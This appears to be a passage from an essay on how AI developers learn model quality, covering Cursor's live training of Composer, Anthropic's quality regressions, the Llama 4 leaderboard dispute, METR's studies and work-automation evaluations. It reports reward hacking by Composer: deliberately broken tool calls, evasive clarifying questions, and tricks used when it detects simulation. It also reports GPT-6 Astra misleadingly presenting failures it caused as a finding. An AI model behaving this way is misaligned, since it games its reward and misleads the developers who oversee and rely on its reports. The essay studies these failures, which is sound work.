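4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, to check for regressions (things the model now does worse).
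5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, two measures of quality improved only modestly: the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error.

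Cursor can release a version every five hours without knowing for certain that each one is better than the last. Suppose that 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied follow-up, and that the rate then fell by 3.13%, to 9.69%. Cursor would need about 73,000 conversations with each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. A very popular product might get that many in hours, but one with 500 conversations a day per version would need almost five months.

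The five-hour cycle also improves only what the reward already measures. Developers discover what the reward or the tests have left out through a longer cycle, which Cursor's Lee Robinson describes in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). In this outer loop, users' comments and A/B tests lead to new evaluations and harder training problems, which then shape the next model. In the basic form of this process, a company releases a model, gathers feedback and trains another. Robinson calls this basic form slow and serial.

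### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer calls tools to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 10% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt earns −0.8 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Tab had also received a reward of 0 for making no suggestion, but in that case Cursor wanted the model to hold back.

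The other reward hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

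Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt at cheating becomes a kind of bug report. This holds only if the reward reflects what users want. Meta's users kept giving hearts to the version that said goodbye too often, and researchers saw the problem only by reading the responses. Cursor also credits its monitoring with catching the problem in its second case.

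### Why people are harder to simulate than computers

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. Cursor can closely copy the computer Composer will work on, including its files, tools and commands. But Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

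According to Jackson and colleagues, the user is the hardest part to simulate. A programmer may leave some of what they want unsaid, or change their mind after seeing a first attempt. Another language model could simulate the user, but Composer would then learn from that model's mistakes about people. Training on real use avoids this source of error.

Simulation has some advantages over live training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, says in the same interview that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare them, whereas a live request gives only one. A failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time but doesn't annoy a customer. Cassano adds that people won't use a bad model, so they can't provide the feedback needed to improve it. Cursor has to teach Composer to reason and use tools before live training can begin, and Dzhulgakov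 describes the live stage as an extra on top of that earlier training.

A company's own staff can reveal some of what users want before release. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, trained a model to find bugs in code changes, and colleagues tried each version in their work. Early versions raised too many false alarms. The training had aimed to improve a score that combines precision P, the share of reported bugs that are real, with recall R, the share of real bugs that the model finds:

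F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

At first β was 1, which weights precision and recall equally. A model with precision 0.5 and recall 0.8 would score 0.62, the same as a model with precision 0.8 and recall 0.5. After the complaints, the team set β to 0.5, so the first model would score 0.54 and the second 0.71. The team could compute either score in the lab, but it learned which one to aim for from people using the tool.

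The team also recorded how long colleagues waited before switching to something else, and used this to penalise slow answers. If 40% of people had switched by a certain time, an answer that took that long received a penalty of about 0.4. Staff may be more patient than customers, or more forgiving of a tool their own company makes, so this is only a proxy for how long customers would wait.

### Feedback on longer tasks

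Most of Composer's interactions are short, and users react to its suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work in the background and users check on them only every few hours or less. A user who responds every 15 minutes gives 32 reactions in an eight-hour day, compared with two for a user who responds every four hours. Users could give more reactions by running several agents at once, but each reaction would still take four hours to arrive.

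Jackson and colleagues also expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. But a clear judgment of the finished work doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Robinson notes that a long attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a bad tool call and an earlier error in reasoning can lead to the same failure. Cursor has been trying to shorten its update cycle, but Cassano expects the company will eventually have to lengthen the cycle again so that Composer can learn from longer tasks.

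### Losses of quality that users noticed first

Users also find faults that developers' tests have missed. In August 2025 people began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Three faults in the systems that run the models were responsible, each with different symptoms. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the first from 5 August to 4 September, with its effects growing from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this fault, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault corrupted some models' output from 25 August, and the third, a compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic had mitigated all three by 12 September and published a detailed postmortem on 17 September.

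The postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic* (2025), says that the company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported.

It happened again in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints to three product changes. The table gives the dates for these changes and two of the 2025 faults.

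| Fault | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Limits on the length of messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

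Anthropic misjudged what people wanted when it changed Claude's default reasoning effort. Its tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and the company guessed that users would accept the trade. Users told Anthropic they would rather have the more capable setting by default, a preference that no coding benchmark could have measured.

In hindsight, the other two faults would have been easier to catch before release. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic didn't catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or staff use, partly because two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 later found it in the code when Anthropic supplied all the relevant files.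 The length limits, which included a cap of 25 words between tool calls, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the limits immediately.

These faults could start causing harm soon after each change, so most of the delay came from noticing and tracing them. In early March, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It later said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. Capabilities researchers can therefore also wait weeks for reliable knowledge, even when a failure is common enough for many people to notice.

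### Needing users and having to wait

Whether researchers need users and how long they have to wait are separate matters. All four combinations occur:

| | Hours or less | Weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| No users needed | Karpathy's five-minute training runs | Tests made of week-long tasks |
| Users needed | Cursor's updates to Composer | A sales test lasting 160 days |

The sales test comes from *SalesLoop* (2026), which describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results. In a 160-day A/B test in two provinces, the system raised the number of sales by 4.7% in one (p = 0.047) and 8.7% in the other (p = 0.002). The product was an expensive durable good, and each salesperson using the system made only about two extra sales in the whole period. Cursor has a great many programmers using it and can learn from their reactions within an hour, whereas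 a sales team has to wait for a large purchase, which few potential customers make.

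## What did the Llama 4 dispute show about leaderboards?

Developers can also get people's opinions of a model before release by entering it on a public leaderboard. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

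In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score on the leaderboard site Arena for one version of its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, but released a different version. Outsiders noticed within days. In a larger study, researchers then accused Arena of letting a few big companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result.

### How votes become a rating

The share of votes that a model wins would be a poor rating, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Chatbot Arena instead uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as many reward models, with the models' scores R on a larger scale and ties left aside:

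P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site fits the scores to all the votes at once, so that the predicted probabilities match the results as closely as possible. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91%.

The formula can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result has odds of 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. A therefore leads C by about 140 points and should win 69% of votes against it, which is odds of 2.25 to 1.

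The leading models now have very close scores. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reproduced in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 51% of the time, and to Kimi K3 only 56% of the time.

Confirming a small gap between two models' leaderboard scores takes many votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that after n votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Two models would each need almost 10,000 votes before a ten-point gap between them reached two standard errors.

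### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Testers soon discovered that the version of Maverick on the leaderboard, labelled as optimised for conversation, was not the one people could download. By 7 April, The Decoder had reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that Maverick performed very differently on LMArena than on other platforms, even when testers used Meta's recommended instructions.

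LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 head-to-head results, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to test the public version and said it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. Meta had called the chat version experimental, so it hadn't hidden the difference entirely, but a reader could easily assume that the score belonged to the public version.

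In the published results, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena turned on style control, a setting that adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. Style therefore accounted for some of its success, but it still ranked well.

The released version ranked far lower. The Decoder reports that it was 32nd on 12 April, and Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it came behind older models such as GPT-4o. By late April it was 35th. A low rank didn't necessarily mean a weak model, since Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below an older model, Qwen 2.5. The released version of Maverick was 15th of 101 models when it came out, on an index of offline benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. It seems to have been a fairly capable model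 whose answers Arena voters didn't much like.

### What people at Meta said

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to services that were still setting the models up. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." Neither point explained why Meta had entered a different version on the leaderboard.

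Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, recorded after the released model had been ranked. He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of the Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for this kind of test had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's chatbot. He gave no figures, and he had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his model was then 35th. Still, Meta was one of the few companies that could compare Arena scores with the behaviour of nearly a billion monthly users.

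In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account. He told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results," according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This suggests the practice went beyond Chatbot Arena. However, The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen the work himself. LeCun also said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

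The affair also hurt Meta's credibility. A year later, when the company published benchmark results for its next model, Muse Spark, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the earlier manipulation and noted that independent experts had not yet confirmed the new results.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues wanted to know how common private testing was. They combined records of two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, but LMArena had removed private models from the data it released. So from January to March 2025, they ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves and their developers.

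"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 64 private models, including 27 from Meta and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. The count is approximate because models' answers about who made them can be wrong. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT.

Part of the advantage of private testing is luck. Suppose a company enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300. After 3,000 votes each, the copies might score 1292, 1297, 1300, 1303 and 1308. If the company publishes only the highest score, the model appears eight points better than it is. The gain shrinks as more votes come in. If another 3,000 votes average out at 1300, the published score falls to 1304, and after 27,000 new votes it is within a point of the true score.

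When the versions' true scores differ, most of the gain is permanent. The table shows the average gain in points over a single typical entry when each version gets 3,000 votes. The last three columns assume that the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, an example from Singh and colleagues.

| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: total gain | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
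|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains. In a summary, their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in the main text it gives about 50 points from 20 versions. The second figure is more believable. Gaining 100 points from ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, but in November 2026 only 39 points separated the first model on the leaderboard from the 22nd.

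LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes arrived. That gain is close to the 14 points in the table for identical versions. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues consider LMArena's assumption unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in ability.

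Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the part of the gain that comes from choosing a better model is a problem. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. But a rival that enters only one version will rank lower even if its models are just as good on average. The model that Arena voters like best may also not be the one customers need.

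The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the researchers' complaint that a company can move up several places by choosing the copy that happens to score higher.

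### Training on Arena questions

Companies that enter more models also see more of voters' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. This data can help a company prepare for later votes because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

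To measure how much such data could help, the researchers gave three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

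| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the kind of knowledge MMLU tests stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. The experiment only partly supports this, because practice at answering chat prompts probably wouldn't teach a model many new facts. A better comparison would have used realistic requests from people who had never visited the Arena.

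LMArena objected that ArenaHard isn't the Arena, since it has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But by Goodhart's law, that correlation may weaken once someone trains a model for the test. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's ArenaHard score, which usually predicts its Arena rank, but it doesn't show how far the rank itself would rise.

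### Competing interests and new rules

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that the project began when Cohere noticed that voters were seeing one of its models less often than its competitors' models. The other authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Cohere stood to gain from stricter rules, but LMArena didn't dispute that companies had tested models privately. It said that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

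LMArena has a commercial interest too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LMArena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The customers include developers whose models LMArena ranks.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. In its reply, LMArena adopted neither proposal, but said it would state explicitly that all companies may test several versions and would mark models it had retired. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the published score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Waiting for new votes removes much of the luck in a score, but companies still benefit from having many versions to choose from.

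Retiring models matters because the formula relies on comparisons through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The questions were also changing. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. An old model's score can therefore reflect questions that people now ask less often.

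IT之家's September *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows that by then the rankings included margins of error and vote counts, and that a new Google model was labelled "preliminary". Arena formally lists new models only after they receive a certain number of votes.

Arena has since started to rank safety as well. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it added an alignment leaderboard in October that covers whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models recognise that they are being tested. Testing with live users may help, but users can report a false claim only if they notice it.

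### What the votes could and couldn't measure

Maverick's score was misleading for two reasons. It came from a model that wasn't available to the public, so even a perfect test would have misled people about the version they could download. Votes were also a weak proxy for usefulness, and Meta had tuned the tested model to win them.

Arena votes fall between offline evaluation and deployment feedback. Voters are real people who choose their own prompts, but they are usually comparing answers instead of relying on one to get something done. They also differ from most customers. Singh and colleagues say that software developers are overrepresented among voters and that voters like puzzles, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

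Zuckerberg's solution was to judge models by their value to users of Meta AI. That is closer to what Meta wants, but users' reactions are a proxy too, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed. Relying on users' reactions also limits how many ideas a company can test. Zuckerberg said in the same interview that each experiment on Meta's advertising system needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people, so even with three and a half billion users, the company has more good ideas than it can try.

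Some of Maverick's clearest weaknesses appeared in an offline test, so the dispute doesn't show that developers can learn about capability only through deployment. The website Fiction.live asked models questions about long stories. At a length of 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1% right, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder reported this two days after the release, and Meta could have run a similar test before it. Arena votes probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

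The released model had a public ranking a week after Meta's announcement, largely because anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard. Private testing was much harder for outsiders to see. Cohere's researchers first heard about it in talks with LMArena that began in November 2024, and needed months of automated visits to the site to find out how much there was.

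## Do higher benchmark scores mean more useful models?

Scores on automatically graded benchmarks don't depend on the tastes of Arena voters, but they can still overstate how useful a model is. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. A model receives the code and the report and writes a fix, and a program runs tests to check it. A model whose fixes pass the tests for 60% of these problems may be able to fix fewer than 60% of similar problems in practice.

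### Code that passed the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR published a study of how many passing fixes a real project would accept. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on Sphinx and pytest, two tools for programmers. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told where each came from, and decided whether they would merge (accept) each one.

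Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR counted that rate as 100%. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment, because all the human-written changes passed the tests.

The average gap between the automated score and the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points before adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together these figures imply the following averages for the five models:

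| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 58% | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 35 points | 24 points |

The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error estimates suggest. They leave out the margin of error on the 68%, which is about 13 points because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good code from an AI model as from a person.

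Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the benchmark score improved while the merge rate barely moved.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

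| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was much worse than the Claude models'. The individual estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. METR is confident that the two columns differ greatly, but not that they rise at different rates.

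METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the models. The maintainers judged changes for old problems without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

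This kind of evidence requires skilled reviewers but no public release. The maintainers worked in private copies of the projects, and a company could ask them to review code from an unreleased model in the same way. METR published about six months after the newest of the five models came out, but at half an hour each, 296 reviews would take four people about a week.

### A benchmark with broken tasks

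Automated tests can also be wrong about whether code works. After finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation.

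An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject correct solutions, while others pass incomplete ones.

If models had failed every broken task, no score could have exceeded about 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because its guesses matched what the tests required. This makes its score hard to interpret as a measure of ability, and some of the 57-point rise may have come from models getting better at passing faulty tests.

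Researchers could get a SWE-Bench Pro score quickly, but for months they didn't know how much to trust it. Experienced engineers found out by auditing the benchmark, without involving users. OpenAI says AI agents now make such audits much easier, so this kind of delay may get shorter.

### Measuring whether AI saves time

The time a tool saves its users is closer to what a company wants to know than whether its code passes tests. METR tried to measure this in two randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

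METR's first trial collected data from 16 developers on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows METR's (2026) results for both trials. A negative number means AI saved time.

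| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In February 2026 METR judged the new data unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that AI could solve in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

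Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would save half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, or 20% of the total time. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

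A year after the first trial began, METR still couldn't say how much the current tools helped. A developer saves or loses time on the first task, so nearly all the delay came from measuring the effect. Wider use of AI made measurement harder because fewer people were willing to work without AI. A company could run such a trial before release by lending the tool to a few dozen skilled developers, but it would still have to wait for them to finish hundreds of real tasks.

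METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which every developer does the same assigned tasks. Assigned tasks would stop developers from choosing which work to submit, but would be less like their normal jobs.

### Epoch AI's own work

Skilled people can judge a model's finished work much faster than a trial can measure the model's effect on productivity. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

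In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. They still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled readers even if the other 78% of the runs were sound.

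*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet the two newer models were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. No model met the employee standard on any task.

Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

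The 17-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is more useful in general. Epoch's test has few tasks, all from one organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. To choose between these results, a company would need to know what work its customers want done.

Epoch got its November results quickly. It published them on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and the same date as on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Epoch therefore probably tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the public could use it. The test required people who knew what good work at Epoch looks like, but it didn't require customers to use the models first.

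### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

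In October 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the increase. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. It allowed $50 of computing per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center says the critic improved the results but doesn't separate that gain from the gain from better models.

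Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace them with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's pass rate matched the human graders' on four older models, then used it on two newer ones.

| Model | Automation rate from human graders | Automation rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

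The judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D file in the right software and inspecting it, which AI agents still do poorly. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match).

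The Remote Labor Index doesn't require a model to be publicly released either. Agents get up to 24 hours for each project, and Anthropic published Fable 5.2's result on the day it launched the model. The index is quick partly because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, where a client has to wait to see whether a website moves up the rankings. They also excluded projects that involve dealing with other people. We can therefore infer little from an agent's score about the kinds of work for which feedback is slowest.

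### More code, but not as many releases

Even acceptable work may not lead to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

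The increase was much smaller at later stages of software development. According to Demirer and colleagues, commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases (versions that developers make available for others to use) only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, which limits how much the extra code can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula shows how strong this limit can be. If the two kinds of effort matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

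Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. To get further, developers would need faster reviewing, testing and decisions about what to build, and a benchmark that gives a model a well-defined problem doesn't measure any of these.

The study doesn't show that the models were less capable than their scores suggested. A model could write excellent code that still has to wait for someone to review it. But a company that judged its coding tool by commits would greatly overestimate how useful it was. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but warns that these totals don't measure how much usable software people produced.

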